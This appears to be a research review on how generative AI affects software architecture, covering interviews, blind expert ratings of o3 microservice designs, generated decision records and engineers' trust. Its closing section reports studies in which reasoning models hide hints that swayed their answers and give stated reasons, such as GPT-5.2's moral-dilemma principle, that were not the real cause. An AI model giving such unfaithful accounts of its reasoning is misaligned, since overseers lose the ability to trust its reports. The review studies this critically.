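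The participants disagreed on how much work to hand over to AI. One avoids using it for many tasks for fear that "I will lose the skills myself" and because they enjoy the work. Another asked, "Why would I do something that the thing can do itself?" A third compared architects to airline pilots, who they said must fly for a certain amount of time without the autopilot.

The group partly agreed that programming skills are more at risk than architectural ones, since architecture has always been about decisions and trade-offs. This is reassuring only if architects keep working through the trade-offs themselves. One participant worried about accepting a workable answer from the AI without exploring the alternatives, and so being "blind to X percent of the solution space". The architect might then never discover that a much better design existed.

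Jasmin Jahić, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, says in the university's interview *How is GenAI changing the role of software architects?* (2026) that expert architects gain the most from these tools because they can quickly tell whether an answer is useful. He thinks that juniors who rely on the tools too heavily may never become experts, which would gradually leave companies with fewer of the experts needed to judge the output. EuroPLoP participants said that juniors also stop learning from senior colleagues when they put their questions to an AI instead. Jahić gives no figures, however, and the interview appears on a page that advertises his course. Only studies that follow architects for years could show whether he is right, and van Heesch and colleagues call for such studies.

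The group also disagreed about whether architects may accept a design they don't fully understand. Some would accept one if they could estimate how far the damage might spread, while others insisted on understanding every decision. One participant argued that ignoring the inside of a component is not irresponsible if the component is well contained and its properties can be measured from outside.

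Measuring the alarm service from outside protects the hospital only against failures that somebody has thought to measure, and it works better for some parts of the service than for others. An architect can test the notifier without knowing how the code works, by sending it a hundred alarms and timing the phones. The filter is harder to test because if it wrongly discards a real alarm, no phone rings, and everything looks normal from outside unless someone compares the filter's output with the monitor's own records.

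Participants used the term "cognitive debt" for the understanding that people lose when they let an AI do the work. Van Heesch and colleagues add that clicking "yes" routinely, without thinking, makes this debt worse. The group usually answered such disputes by saying that oversight should depend on how critical a decision is. This helps with a single decision but does less to protect skills, which an architect could lose over hundreds of small, noncritical tasks.

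### What practitioners ask ChatGPT

Interviewees and focus groups describe their habits from memory. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs in Software Design*, also looked at records of what people did. They searched GitHub for public links to ChatGPT conversations from May 2023 to January 2025 and collected 3,217 conversations. Of these, 291 concerned software design and contained 376 design tasks.

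Fifty-two of the tasks were architecture design, such as dividing a system into services. They took a median of 11 rounds of conversation, and none ended after a single round. Choosing or applying a design pattern, a standard solution to a common coding problem, took a median of two rounds. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because patterns are well documented, whereas an architecture depends on facts about the project that the developer has to supply bit by bit. This is plausible and fits what the EuroPLoP participants said about specifications. However, the number of rounds doesn't show whether the result was good, since a long conversation can be a productive exploration or a struggle.

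In half of the architecture tasks, the developer began by asking for information rather than a design. Only 14% of the 376 tasks began with a request to check an existing design. Most of these developers were using ChatGPT as an assistant, but a chat window in 2023 offered few other ways to use it. The records cover only conversations that people chose to make public, so they probably leave out many failures.

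Wang and colleagues then surveyed practitioners in June 2025. They sent 1,130 invitations and received 65 valid responses (5.8%), nine of them from architects. The benefits respondents most often named in their own words were faster searching for design knowledge (25 people) and early detection of design flaws (22). The most common complaints were that answers were too long (32) and that the generated code would not run without changes (28).

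Only eight people complained that the models depend too heavily on being given the right context, although this was a central concern in the interviews and the focus group. All eight had more than five years of experience. Perhaps experienced people work on systems where context matters more, or are better at noticing when it is missing. With so few people, the pattern could also be due to chance.

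Some of the complaints are now out of date. Eleven respondents found it hard to upload a project's files, and one described a directory tree of 100 files ending up as 20 or 30 files in no particular order. A coding agent avoids this problem by reading the files where they are.

The low response rate makes the percentages almost useless as estimates for a wider group. Twenty-two of the 65 respondents, or 34%, mentioned early detection of flaws. Among all 1,130 people invited, the true share could be anywhere from 2%, if none of the other 1,065 would have mentioned it, to 96%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey data aren't enough to narrow the range, and people who dislike these tools may have been less inclined to answer. Wang and colleagues make no claim about practitioners in general, and they excluded anyone who had never discussed design issues with a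 language model, which leaves out architects who refuse to use one. Ruiyin Li and Peng Liang worked on both this survey and MAAD, so the survey is not a fully independent check on the MAAD interviews.

### Practitioners who would delegate more

Some practitioners are happy to give up design work. One survey respondent listed requirements, documentation, technology selection and detailed architecture design among the "early stage crappy jobs" that a model takes away, leaving more time for coding. At EuroPLoP, a participant enthusiastically described how Claude agreed that a component should become a separate service and then split it off. Another claimed that one architect with AI can now do what used to require a team, to which someone replied, "Tell that to the enterprise".

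The participants also heard about a logistics company whose old system, several million lines long, had seemed impossible to modernise. A small team reportedly spent several weeks building a harness that captured what the system must always do, then replaced the system with a much smaller equivalent. Van Heesch and colleagues note that nobody has verified the story. Even if it is true, the team still had to work out which behaviour to preserve, and that is a large part of an architect's job.

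In *Recovering Software Architecture Intent from Historical Work Items using Generative AI* (Storck, Eisenreich and Wagner, 2026), three senior practitioners at a European technology and consulting company judged generated diagrams of projects they knew well. The tool reads a project's old work items, which are the short descriptions of features and tasks in a team's planning software, and draws the system's surroundings and main parts. The practitioners found the diagrams accurate and said the tool reduced hours of drawing to minutes. They would use unchecked diagrams inside the company, but would want a person to check and edit anything meant for a client.

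This supports delegation, but for a less risky task than design. The tool describes a system that already exists, so its mistakes may mislead readers, whereas design mistakes can end up in the system. The three experts were also unusually able to notice mistakes. When Storck and colleagues traced the errors the experts had pointed out, they found that the diagrams included planned features that nobody had built and left out existing ones that nobody had documented. A new employee, who would have the most use for such a diagram, could not have spotted these errors.

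The experts also saw only one set of diagrams, and their approval applies to that set. Another run might have connected the components differently. When Storck and colleagues ran the tool ten times on each project with identical settings, the number of components stayed fairly stable, while the number of connections varied more.

### What interviews can and cannot establish

Interviews are a good way to find out what people need. They also reveal working practices that no benchmark would detect, such as building the first feature by hand for an agent to copy. They also show what people say they would accept, and Storck and colleagues' experts, for example, drew a line between internal and client use. But what people say they would accept may differ from what they do under a deadline.

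They cannot measure how often generated designs are wrong. Suppose that the six MAAD interviewees had searched all ten designs for dangerous faults and found none, which is more than Li and colleagues report. If a share *p* of all such designs contains a dangerous fault, the chance that ten randomly chosen designs contain none is:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰

If a fraction *p* of designs have a dangerous fault, the chance of finding none in ten designs stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 26%. A perfect result could therefore occur even if one design in four had a dangerous fault. Interviewing sixty people about the same ten designs would not help much, because the limit depends on the number of designs. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 designs without a dangerous fault, assuming reviewers never miss one. Engineers in regulated industries can explain what evidence they would want before trusting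 a design, but their opinions can't replace that evidence.

The interviewees' situation may also have influenced their answers. The MAAD interviewees were speaking to one of the tool's creators, which may have made them kinder about it, but architects judging whether a tool should replace architects have a reason to be harsher. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out. The interviewees also knew that a model had produced the designs. If architects do favour their own solutions, as P1 believed, some would have marked the designs down for that reason alone, and more interviews of the same kind would not show by how much.

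## How do experts rate generated designs when they do not know who made them?

Reviewers who know that a model produced a design may judge it too harshly, as the MAAD interviewees may have done, or too generously, if they are impressed that a machine could produce it. In a blind review, reviewers rate several designs under neutral labels such as A, B and C, without knowing which ones people made.

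Blinding removes the effect of the label but doesn't measure it. To measure it, researchers would have to show the same design to two groups of architects under different labels:

label effect = average rating when labelled "human" − average rating when labelled "generated"

Blinding also does little about a preference for one's own work, because an architect would recognise her own design under any label.

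### Three designs without names

Albuquerque, Renan and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Requirements to Microservice Architectures*, compared generated and human designs blind. They used OpenAI's o3 model and two small open-source systems, an online bookshop (Bookstore) and a veterinary clinic (PetClinic). Both consist of microservices, small programs that run separately and call one another over a network.

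The researchers tidied up the requirements for each system, ending up with at least ten functional ones, and asked o3 to list the services, their duties and the links between them. The model received only the instructions and requirements in one condition, and also a worked example of a design for a different system in the other. They ran each condition once per system, which produced four designs in total.

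The third design for each system was the one programmers had built, which an analysis tool had reconstructed from the code. The researchers drew all three in the same notation and at the same level of detail. The experts, who each had at least five years' experience designing distributed systems, read the requirements and rated the designs separately.

### Counting the links

Before turning to the experts, Albuquerque and colleagues counted how far each generated design agreed with the implemented one. PetClinic has 26 links between its services. Without an example, o3 drew 48, of which 22 were correct and 26 were extra, and it missed four. Precision is the share of the model's links that are in the implemented design, and recall is the share of the implemented links that the model found:

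precision = 22 / (22 + 26) = 22 / 48 ≈ 0.46

recall = 22 / (22 + 4) = 22 / 26 ≈ 0.85

| Design | Correct links | Extra | Missing | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookstore, no example | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Bookstore, with example | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| PetClinic, no example | 22 | 26 | 4 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| PetClinic, with example | 24 | 10 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The recall of 0.85 means little because the model drew most of the possible links. It proposed eight services for PetClinic, which can have at most 8 × 7 = 56 one-way links between them, and it drew 48. A design that linked every service to every other would never miss a link between services it had named. The alarm service needs three links between its four components. At the same density it would have about ten, including needless calls from the notifier to the filter and from the router to the gateway,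 and a fault in one component could spread to all the others.

With the example, the model drew 34 of 56 possible links, or 61%, almost the same density as the implemented design. It also found all seven of PetClinic's services, whereas it had missed one before. Naming the parts was easier than connecting them, as in the Beihang benchmark.

An extra element isn't necessarily a mistake. Several experts complained that the implemented PetClinic had no separate service for pets, and they praised the design made with an example for having one. That service is probably the single extra element counted in the design.

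### What the experts preferred

The experts scored each design from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) on correctness, completeness, modularity and plausibility. Correctness meant that the services and links followed from the requirements, and completeness meant that nothing required was missing. Modularity meant clear duties and few needless connections. Plausibility meant that a team could realistically build and run the design. The group's first report on the experiment, *Toward Generating Microservice Architectures from Textual Requirements with Large Language Models* (Pereira, Albuquerque and colleagues, September 2025), gives all the averages.

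| Design | Correctness | Completeness | Modularity | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookstore, implemented | 3.70 | 3.35 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Bookstore, no example | 3.50 | 4.25 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| Bookstore, with example | 4.75 | 4.50 | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| PetClinic, implemented | 3.25 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| PetClinic, no example | 3.50 | 3.75 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| PetClinic, with example | 4.50 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.50 |

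The designs made with an example came first on seven of the eight measures and tied with the implemented Bookstore on the eighth. Designs made without an example scored higher than the human designs on completeness but only 2.00 for plausibility. The experts' comments explain the low score. One described the PetClinic version as "connecting everything with everything", and others noticed that its services were calling the gateway, which is meant to receive outside requests.

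Experts criticized even the winning designs. They thought the order service in Bookstore and the administration service in PetClinic still had too many connections. They also questioned Bookstore's login service, saying it was not based on any requirement. Pereira and colleagues say the requirements mentioned it once, and omitting it had counted as an error in the design made without an example.

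### Four experts or six?

Four experts almost certainly rated the designs, although both reports describe recruiting six and the 2026 article still refers to a sample of six. Pereira and colleagues state in their abstract and results that four architects did the rating, and every average for a generated design is a multiple of a quarter. Six whole-number ratings can't average 4.75, because they would have to total 28.5, but three fives and a four average exactly 4.75.

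Two averages for the implemented Bookstore, 3.70 and 3.35, fit neither number. The 3.70 could be 3.75 truncated to 3.7, but no quarter-point score rounds to 3.35, so it may be a typo. An error of that size wouldn't change the ranking.

With four raters, one person changing one score by one point shifts the average by 0.25. The gap in plausibility for PetClinic, 4.50 against 2.25, is large, a total of nine rating points across the four raters, but four people are still very few. If each were equally likely to prefer either of two designs, all four would pick the generated one by luck one time in 16. Using eight measures doesn't do much to rule out luck, because the same people supplied all the scores and someone who likes a design tends to score it well on every measure.

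It is also unclear how well the blinding worked. According to the method sections, the researchers shuffled the labels for each expert, but the 2026 results describe A as the implemented design, B as the one made without an example and C as the one made with it. The researchers may have relabelled the designs for publication. If every expert saw them in that order, though, the favourite always came last, right after the design that scored lowest for plausibility. Experts also remarked on the odd use of "Server" in the names of the implemented PetClinic's services, which could have revealed its origin. A simple check would have been to ask the experts to guess which design was which, but neither report mentions doing this.

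### An uneven contest

The human designers and the models did not work under the same conditions. The models were given a list of requirements that the researchers had edited for the study. Programmers had built the two systems earlier, for their own purposes, yet the experts judged their designs against that same list. Those designs were reconstructed from code, and Albuquerque and colleagues acknowledge that the reconstruction may have missed some links. A fairer test would give several architects and several models the same task.

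The model, however, had human help from an example design that the researchers wrote themselves. Pereira and colleagues say they matched it to the complexity and subject area of the two target systems. The example may have influenced how densely o3 connected services as well as how it laid out its answer. Albuquerque and colleagues accept that they can't separate these effects, or rule out that a single run with the example happened to go well. The good scores are therefore for a model working from a person's design, which is a common way to use these tools, rather than for a model working alone.

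Of the three PetClinic designs, only the implemented one is known to have been built, yet it scored 2.25 for plausibility, or how realistic it would be to build and run. The experts may have been right that it was a poor design, since poor designs often work when built. But they were scoring how the diagrams looked to them, and the generated design that scored 4.50 was never run.

### Rating one decision at a time

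Most other expert ratings concern architecture decision records (ADRs) rather than whole designs. *DRAFT-ing Architectural Design Decisions using LLMs* (Dhar, Kakran and colleagues, 2025) tested four ways of generating ADRs: a direct prompt, a prompt with two similar records from a database as examples, fine-tuning (training a model further on existing records), and DRAFT, the group's own method, which combines the examples with fine-tuning. The models had to write either a decision from its context or a whole record from its title.

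The raters saw the four outputs in random order without knowing which method produced each. But they knew that all four were generated, and they saw the human original beside them as the reference. Readers can therefore use the ratings to compare the methods, but not to tell whether people or models write better decisions.

Two of the researchers rated 64 cases, and outside raters then judged 14 of them. A senior architect with more than ten years in industry rated all 14, and two doctoral students with two years in industry rated seven each. The table gives the average scores, out of five, for how well the output followed sound architectural principles.

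| Task and raters | Direct prompt | Retrieved examples | Fine-tuning | DRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision, researchers | 3.38 | 3.55 | 3.48 | 3.68 |
| Decision, outside raters | 3.46 | 3.82 | 2.93 | 2.82 |
| Whole record, researchers | 2.98 | 3.09 | 3.09 | 3.25 |
| Whole record, outside raters | 2.50 | 3.57 | 2.32 | 2.32 |

The researchers rated their own method, DRAFT, first in both tasks, while the outside raters placed it last or joint last. Blinding may not have prevented the researchers from favouring their own method, because DRAFT writes unusually short decisions and they could have unintentionally recognised its style after months of working with its output. They may also have simply preferred short decisions, since the human originals are short too.

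The result from outside raters depends heavily on the senior architect. For whole records, the architect gave the method with retrieved examples 4.14 and no other method more than 2.14, while the students saw little difference between the four methods. When Dhar and colleagues combined all the raters on the 14 shared cases, no significant difference remained. Agreement between the two researchers was modest, ranging from 0.21 to 0.35 depending on the task and the question, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

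Length may explain part of the senior architect's choice. For whole records, outputs generated with retrieved examples averaged 680 tokens (word fragments), against 182 for DRAFT. The extra text often contained reasons, which an architect needs, but raters complained that it sometimes contained unsupported details. The methods also ran on different models, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the method.

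Across all rater groups and methods, outputs scored higher for sound architecture than for closeness to the human original. Dhar and colleagues take this to mean that models often propose a valid alternative to what the architect chose. That fits the PetClinic result, where experts welcomed a service the real system lacked.

### Resemblance to human records

This difference between being sound and resembling human work matters because many researchers score generated records automatically by their similarity to human ones. Gupta, Feitosa and Dhar (2026) did this in *Context Matters*, using more than 4,500 ADRs from 750 open-source projects. Giving a model the project's last three to five records brought its output closer to what people had written, and made more difference than using a larger model. But Gupta and colleagues warn that greater similarity doesn't necessarily mean better documentation.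 For example, some human records only link to a wiki page for the reasons, so a generated record that explains the reasons in full gets a lower score for being different.

This problem also affects Dhar and colleagues' human ratings, because they used similarity scores to choose which model's output the raters would see for each method. GPT-5, which they estimated to be the largest model they tested, had the lowest similarity score for whole records under a direct prompt, and no rater saw its output.

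da Silva and Gama (2026), in *GADR*, relied more on people. Their tool drafts ADRs from transcripts of meetings, using Gemini 3.1 Pro and a cycle of criticism and revision. Four senior architects read five transcripts and listed the decisions they found, and the tool captured most of them. Fifteen students then answered questions about the drafts and generally found them clear and useful. This wasn't a blind comparison with human records, and the students were judging accounts of their own projects, which makes them good witnesses to what their teams decided but less qualified to judge the architecture.

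One draft, for a team building an online shooting game, included a requirement that the network support 500 simultaneous connections and more than 5,000 daily users. Nobody had said this in the meeting, and Da Silva and Gama traced the figures to an unrelated project's ADR that the tool had retrieved as background. A blind rater who hadn't attended the meeting would have no reason to doubt the figures and might score the record higher for being specific. In the alarm service, an invented limit on simultaneous alarms could look just as convincing and lead the hospital to buy the wrong server.

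### How far this supports replacing architects

In the microservice study, experts who didn't know who had made the designs preferred o3's version to the one people had built, for both systems, when o3 had an example to follow. This is evidence against the general claim that people design better than models. Without an example, o3 did poorly, but newer models have since overtaken it, so that result is weak evidence about what models need now.

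Albuquerque and colleagues nevertheless conclude that human validation remains essential. Their ratings don't establish that, because no expert corrected a design for comparison with the original. A better reason for caution is that the experiment didn't test large or unfamiliar systems. Its two systems have seven services each, and the number of possible links grows much faster than the number of services, from 42 for seven services to 4,830 for seventy. A tendency to draw too many links would therefore do far more damage in a large system. Online shops and appointment systems are also familiar subjects, and the code for both systems was public, so o3's training data may have included these designs.

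The requirements were also all functional. None set a deadline comparable to the alarm service's ten seconds or described what should happen when a server fails, so neither the model nor the experts had to weigh one quality attribute against another to meet a stated target. The choice between a central router and one on every ward depends almost entirely on such trade-offs.

The experts also worked from the same documents as the model and had no users to ask, so they could verify that a design met the written requirements but not validate that it met users' needs. Such a panel might well give the alarm service's fingerprint design high scores for correctness and completeness, because the design does not conflict with the written requirements. Hiding who made each design would make the panel fairer to the model but would not give the experts any more information about the ward.

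## Why do engineers find generated designs hard to trust?

The experts in the blind comparisons only had to score designs, but engineers who build car brakes or medical devices must also find a design's faults before it goes into a product, and then defend the design to colleagues and auditors. Shah, Hussein and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement*, interviewed ten engineers from such industries and concluded that poor explainability is a key barrier to using generated designs. Explainability is how well a given person can learn why an output is as it is, in the setting where they must use it. It depends on the person as well as the tool, so an explanation that satisfies the engineer who wrote the requirements may make no sense to an auditor.

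The interviews show that checking generated designs can be slow and frustrating. They give weaker support to the idea that explanations would solve this, because many complaints were about designs that were wrong.

### Ten interviews in regulated industries

Shah and colleagues used LinkedIn to recruit requirements engineers with between two and more than 20 years of experience, from fields including aerospace, cars, medical devices, energy and telecoms. Seven used AI tools to turn requirements into diagrams. The other three, who all worked on embedded systems (computers built into machines), had stopped using the tools. Including them was a good choice because a survey of current users would have missed the people with the strongest objections.

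The interviews lasted 90 to 120 minutes. Two researchers independently labelled 1,163 passages in the transcripts, using 59 different labels. Their agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which means that they applied the labels consistently, but not that they chose the right ones. The most common challenge, "non-explainable outputs", had three sub-labels: missing elements, oversimplified behaviour and no error handling. Despite the name, all three describe faults in a diagram rather than a lack of reasons.

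The engineers gave examples of these faults. In one car project, the generated diagrams left out interactions between the braking system and the central controller, with no warning that anything was missing. In a medical device project, the tool filled in a default timeout for escalating unanswered alerts. The same mistake in the alarm service would replace the 20-second rule with, say, a two-minute one. Another tool treated a "load balancer" as a device that spreads network traffic, but in a power grid it redistributes electrical load.

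Finding such faults took time. A telecoms engineer's team had planned two weeks for a design phase, but manual checking stretched it to nearly six. An engineer in industrial automation said his team spent longer checking the output than they would have spent doing the work by hand. One automotive team compared each generated diagram with a reference diagram it had drawn itself, so the tool could save little work.

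Shah and colleagues later write that practitioners reported validation taking three times longer than planned. This claim seems to be based on the telecoms project alone, and the two weeks was an estimate, not a measurement of how long the same work took without the tool. Other participants said the tools produced first drafts in minutes, when diagrams had once taken days or weeks. The interviews show that checking can use up the time saved, but not how often it does.

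The interview questions may also have influenced the conclusion. One part of each interview asked about problems caused by unexplained outputs, which would encourage people to describe any problem in those terms. Still, the concern isn't limited to these ten people. *Opportunities and Limitations of GenAI in RE* (2026) lists poor interpretability among the issues that earlier research linked to low trust.

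The error findings come from participants who used early diagram tools such as DiagramGPT, MyMap.ai and ChatUML. One who had stopped using them said that such tools only "rearrange words into structured formats". Models have improved a lot since then, so these findings are weak evidence of how often a tool in late 2026 would leave out the brakes. Engineers still need to understand a design and defend it.

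### Wrong, unexplained or indefensible

Shah and colleagues treat three different complaints as one problem. An explanation would help with each to a different degree.

| Complaint | Example from the interviews | What an explanation could do |
|---|---|---|
| The design is wrong | No link between the brakes and the controller | Help someone find the fault, but not correct it |
| The design comes without reasons | A tool left out a required pause and didn't say why | Supply the reasons, if they are true |
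| Nobody can defend the design to an auditor | A team hides generated diagrams from outsiders | Help to build the case, once someone has checked it |

An explanation such as "No requirement gives a timeout, so this design assumes two minutes" would have let the engineer correct the assumed timeout at once. The missing brake link is harder to find because the diagram has nothing to attach an explanation to. Someone has to start from the requirements and look for any that no part of the design addresses, as the car team did with its own traceability table. A more accurate model would also solve the problem, even if it gave no explanations.

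An aerospace engineer recalled heated debates on one project because the tool gave no justifications and everyone had to rely on their own judgment. Explanations would have given the team something to check, but convincing wrong ones could have ended the debate too early.

An auditor mainly needs reasons to believe that the design is safe, rather than an account of how a model produced it. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026) says that safety-critical industries already accept tools whose inner workings nobody has certified, as long as qualified people verify the outputs within an approved process. An engineer can therefore check a generated diagram, write her own justification and defend the design as hers. The article also says that engineers often reconstruct their reasons for a certification review instead of recording them when they make a decision. Human designs can therefore have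 the same weakness, a justification written after the fact, and an auditor may not be able to tell.

One established format for such a defence is the assurance case, which sets out claims, the arguments for them and the supporting evidence. According to *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026), this format makes assumptions explicit and lets reviewers check systematically for gaps. For the alarm service, the claim might be that every unanswered alarm reaches the nursing station within 20 seconds, with timed tests as evidence. A model could draft the argument, but the tests would still be needed.

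### What the engineers asked for

The engineers most often asked for automatic links from each part of a design to the requirement behind it. One wanted to trace any change to the exact sentence that had triggered it. Another imagined clicking on a component to see why it was there and how it related to safety rules. The aerospace engineer thought this could save days or even weeks.

They also wanted justifications that fit their field. The industrial automation engineer described a tool that proposes removing a synchronisation step for efficiency. He said its justification should also mention that systems built to IEC 61131-3, a standard for industrial controllers, need redundancy for safety verification. Finally, the engineers asked for automatic checks against standards, with an immediate warning when a required element was missing. Shah and colleagues did not build or test any of these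 features, so the expected savings are the engineers' informed guesses.

Links to requirements have advanced the most. MAAD already labels its design elements with requirement numbers. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes RADIANT, a more thorough method for safety-critical systems. An engineer writes a structured model of the requirements, and language-model agents generate the later models from it. Each link records the location and version of the elements it connects. If the hospital changed 20 seconds to 30, a program could follow the links and list every affected element.

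However, a program can follow a link even if it is wrong, and in RADIANT a language model writes the links. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) describes a useful way to test such output, in which people judge whether a model has found the right links between project goals and related discussions and, separately, how well it explains them.

RADIANT also translates its generated behaviour models into a mathematical notation and uses a program to check two properties. The first is freedom from deadlock, where parts of the system wait for each other forever. The second is convergence, which rules out endless internal activity. If a model fails, the program returns a counterexample that an agent uses to repair the model. In a case study of an underwater vehicle, the generated model passed both checks. These checks provide guarantees about the model that no explanation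 could. But an alarm service that waited two minutes to escalate could still pass, because neither check covers the length of the wait.

Wei and colleagues report that RADIANT cut development time by a factor of 10 to 15 in a study with six participants. The method shifts effort to the requirements, the only part that people still write by hand. The engineer has to split complex requirements into single requirements and mark which words name general concepts and which name particular instances. The result can only be as good as those requirements. For example, the links will not include a nurse's habit of handing over her phone if nobody wrote it down.

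*Abductive Vibe Coding (Extended Abstract)* (2026) proposes turning an agent's rationale into a checklist of claims for an engineer to verify. In its example, the claim that a program never prints accusatory text becomes two smaller tasks, listing every phrase the program can print and checking each one. For the alarm service, the claim "the filter never delays a critical alarm" would become a list of every route from the gateway to the router, with a check on each. This is only a proposal, but an engineer could use the checklist without trusting the rationale.

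Automatic checks against standards seem less mature. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes a tool that helps railway engineers consult technical standards, and warns that safety-critical use needs rigorous validation and clear fallbacks. Finding the relevant clause is also easier than deciding whether a design satisfies it.

### Trust in GPT's answers about architecture

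In the blog post *Can You Trust GPT with Your System Design?*, Miroslaw Staron, a professor of software engineering in Gothenburg, reports that engineers rated GPT's trustworthiness as only moderate, and he describes its precision as "really bad (guessing is much better)". The post summarises Soliman and Keim's study *Do Large Language Models Contain Software Architectural Knowledge?*, whose results are less dramatic.

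Fourteen software engineers on a master's course asked GPT-3.5 a total of 236 questions about HDFS, an open-source system for storing large files across many machines. They averaged three years' experience in industry and one in architecture. They had first worked out the correct answers from the system's design documents, developer discussions and source code.

About 40% of the points in GPT-3.5's answers were correct, and the answers included about 59% of the points they should have. Soliman and Keim did not test guessing, and comparing 40% with a coin toss isn't useful, because naming a system's components isn't a yes-or-no question. Precision was lower for questions about design rationale (0.35) than for those about components and connectors (0.51), which fits Staron's statement that performance "dipped significantly" on rationale, but recall was slightly higher (0.62 against 0.57). The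 model did worst on questions about alternatives the developers had considered but not built.

The engineers rated the answers' trustworthiness at an average of 2.57 out of five. When they explained their low ratings, they cited unclear arguments in 59% of cases and a lack of evidence in 49%. Their low trust was justified, since most of the points were wrong. Clearer arguments for the same points would have raised the ratings and made the answers more dangerous. These engineers could recognise many of the errors because they had already researched the answers, which a new developer on the project wouldn't have done.

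*LLMs for Software Architecture Knowledge* (Soliman, Ashraf and colleagues, 2026) tested seven other models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, on 229 of these questions, and precision was still low. But the models in both studies had to answer from memory, while a coding agent in late 2026 can open the source code and cite the file that supports its answer. That addresses the complaint about evidence, so neither study is a good guide to how far to trust such an agent.

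### Can a model write a good rationale?

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, tested rationale on its own. They collected 100 architecture decisions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and the code-hosting site GitHub, along with the reasons people had given for each. They then gave five models each problem and decision and asked for the rationale. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old.

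The researchers sorted every argument into four groups. "Insightful" arguments matched one given by a person. "Helpful" ones were correct but didn't match a person's argument. "Uncertain" ones were too vague to judge or lacked context, and "misleading" ones were wrong. The table gives the averages for the five models.

| Method | Insightful | Helpful | Uncertain | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
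| Direct prompt | 27.4% | 64.5% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 23.7% | 69.4% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| Five cooperating agents | 26.7% | 67.6% | 4.1% | 1.6% |

These are good results for old models. The share of insightful arguments is low mostly because the models generated between four and six arguments per decision, while people gave about two. The share of misleading arguments is also small, but each rationale contains several arguments, so a larger share of rationales can be affected. With a direct prompt, the models produced an average of 14 misleading arguments each across the 100 decisions, so up to one rationale in seven contained one. One such argument, generated by GPT-3.5, was that running parts of a program as separate processes would use resources more efficiently, which ignores the overhead of passing data between them.

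The researchers, not outside architects, rated the arguments. One researcher rated all of them and three others reviewed the results. They knew that models had written the arguments.

With a direct prompt, only 16% of the rationales discussed any weakness of the decision. This would be a serious omission in an ADR, but it is easy to fix, because the models did analyse disadvantages when the step-by-step prompt told them to. Zhou and colleagues found it harder to supply knowledge of the project. For example, when one team chose the Debian operating system, its members considered the time they would lose by migrating from other systems. The models' rationales typically lacked such arguments from experience.

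Zhou and colleagues asked the models to justify only decisions that people had already accepted. They included no bad decisions for comparison, so the study doesn't show that a good rationale is a sign of a good decision. A capable model could probably write persuasive cases both for one central alarm router and for a router on every ward.

A convincing rationale is evidence for a decision only if good decisions get one more often than bad decisions do. Suppose that half of all decisions are good, and that a model can write a convincing rationale for 95% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. The chance that a decision with a convincing rationale is good is then:

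0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

Reading the rationale has raised the architect's confidence from 50% to 51%. Checking its claims against the ward could raise it much further.

### Is the stated reason the real one?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its output. A rationale can be correct about the design and still be unfaithful. For instance, a central router is easier to maintain, but a model might have chosen it only because an example in its instructions had one.

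Researchers often test for this by adding a hint to a question, such as a suggestion that a particular answer is correct. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its stated reasoning mentions the hint. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which these models disclosed the hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites a 2026 evaluation by Young of 12 open models, whose faithfulness ranged from about 40% to 90%. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models are more faithful than other models but far from perfect.

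Another method is to interfere with the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after researchers corrupt the steps that supposedly led to it, the model probably didn't depend on those steps.

A model's explanation of a design may not reveal where parts of it came from. For example, da Silva and Gama's tool specified 500 simultaneous connections for a game, a figure it took from an unrelated project. If asked why the game needed so many, a model could easily have given a sensible account of expected player numbers. A log of the documents the tool had retrieved would be better evidence of the figure's source.

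The best recent evidence is more favourable to explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's answer for a slightly different patient, with and without its explanation of the first answer. The researchers measured the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

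gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations contained information about its behaviour. A model's own explanations were also more useful than those written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have some access to their own decision-making.

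Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five observers to the wrong prediction. For GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the figure was 6% to 8%. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, so the principle can't have been the whole reason for its first answer.

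Newer models have since replaced these, but their explanations aren't necessarily more faithful. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and faithfulness among the commercial models. The study's questions had only two possible answers, whereas an architecture involves many connected decisions.

An architect could adapt the same test. Suppose a generated design uses a central router, and the stated reason is that the wards have no room for servers. She could edit the specification to give the wards room, then generate several designs from each version. If the central router is just as common in both sets, the lack of space probably wasn't decisive.

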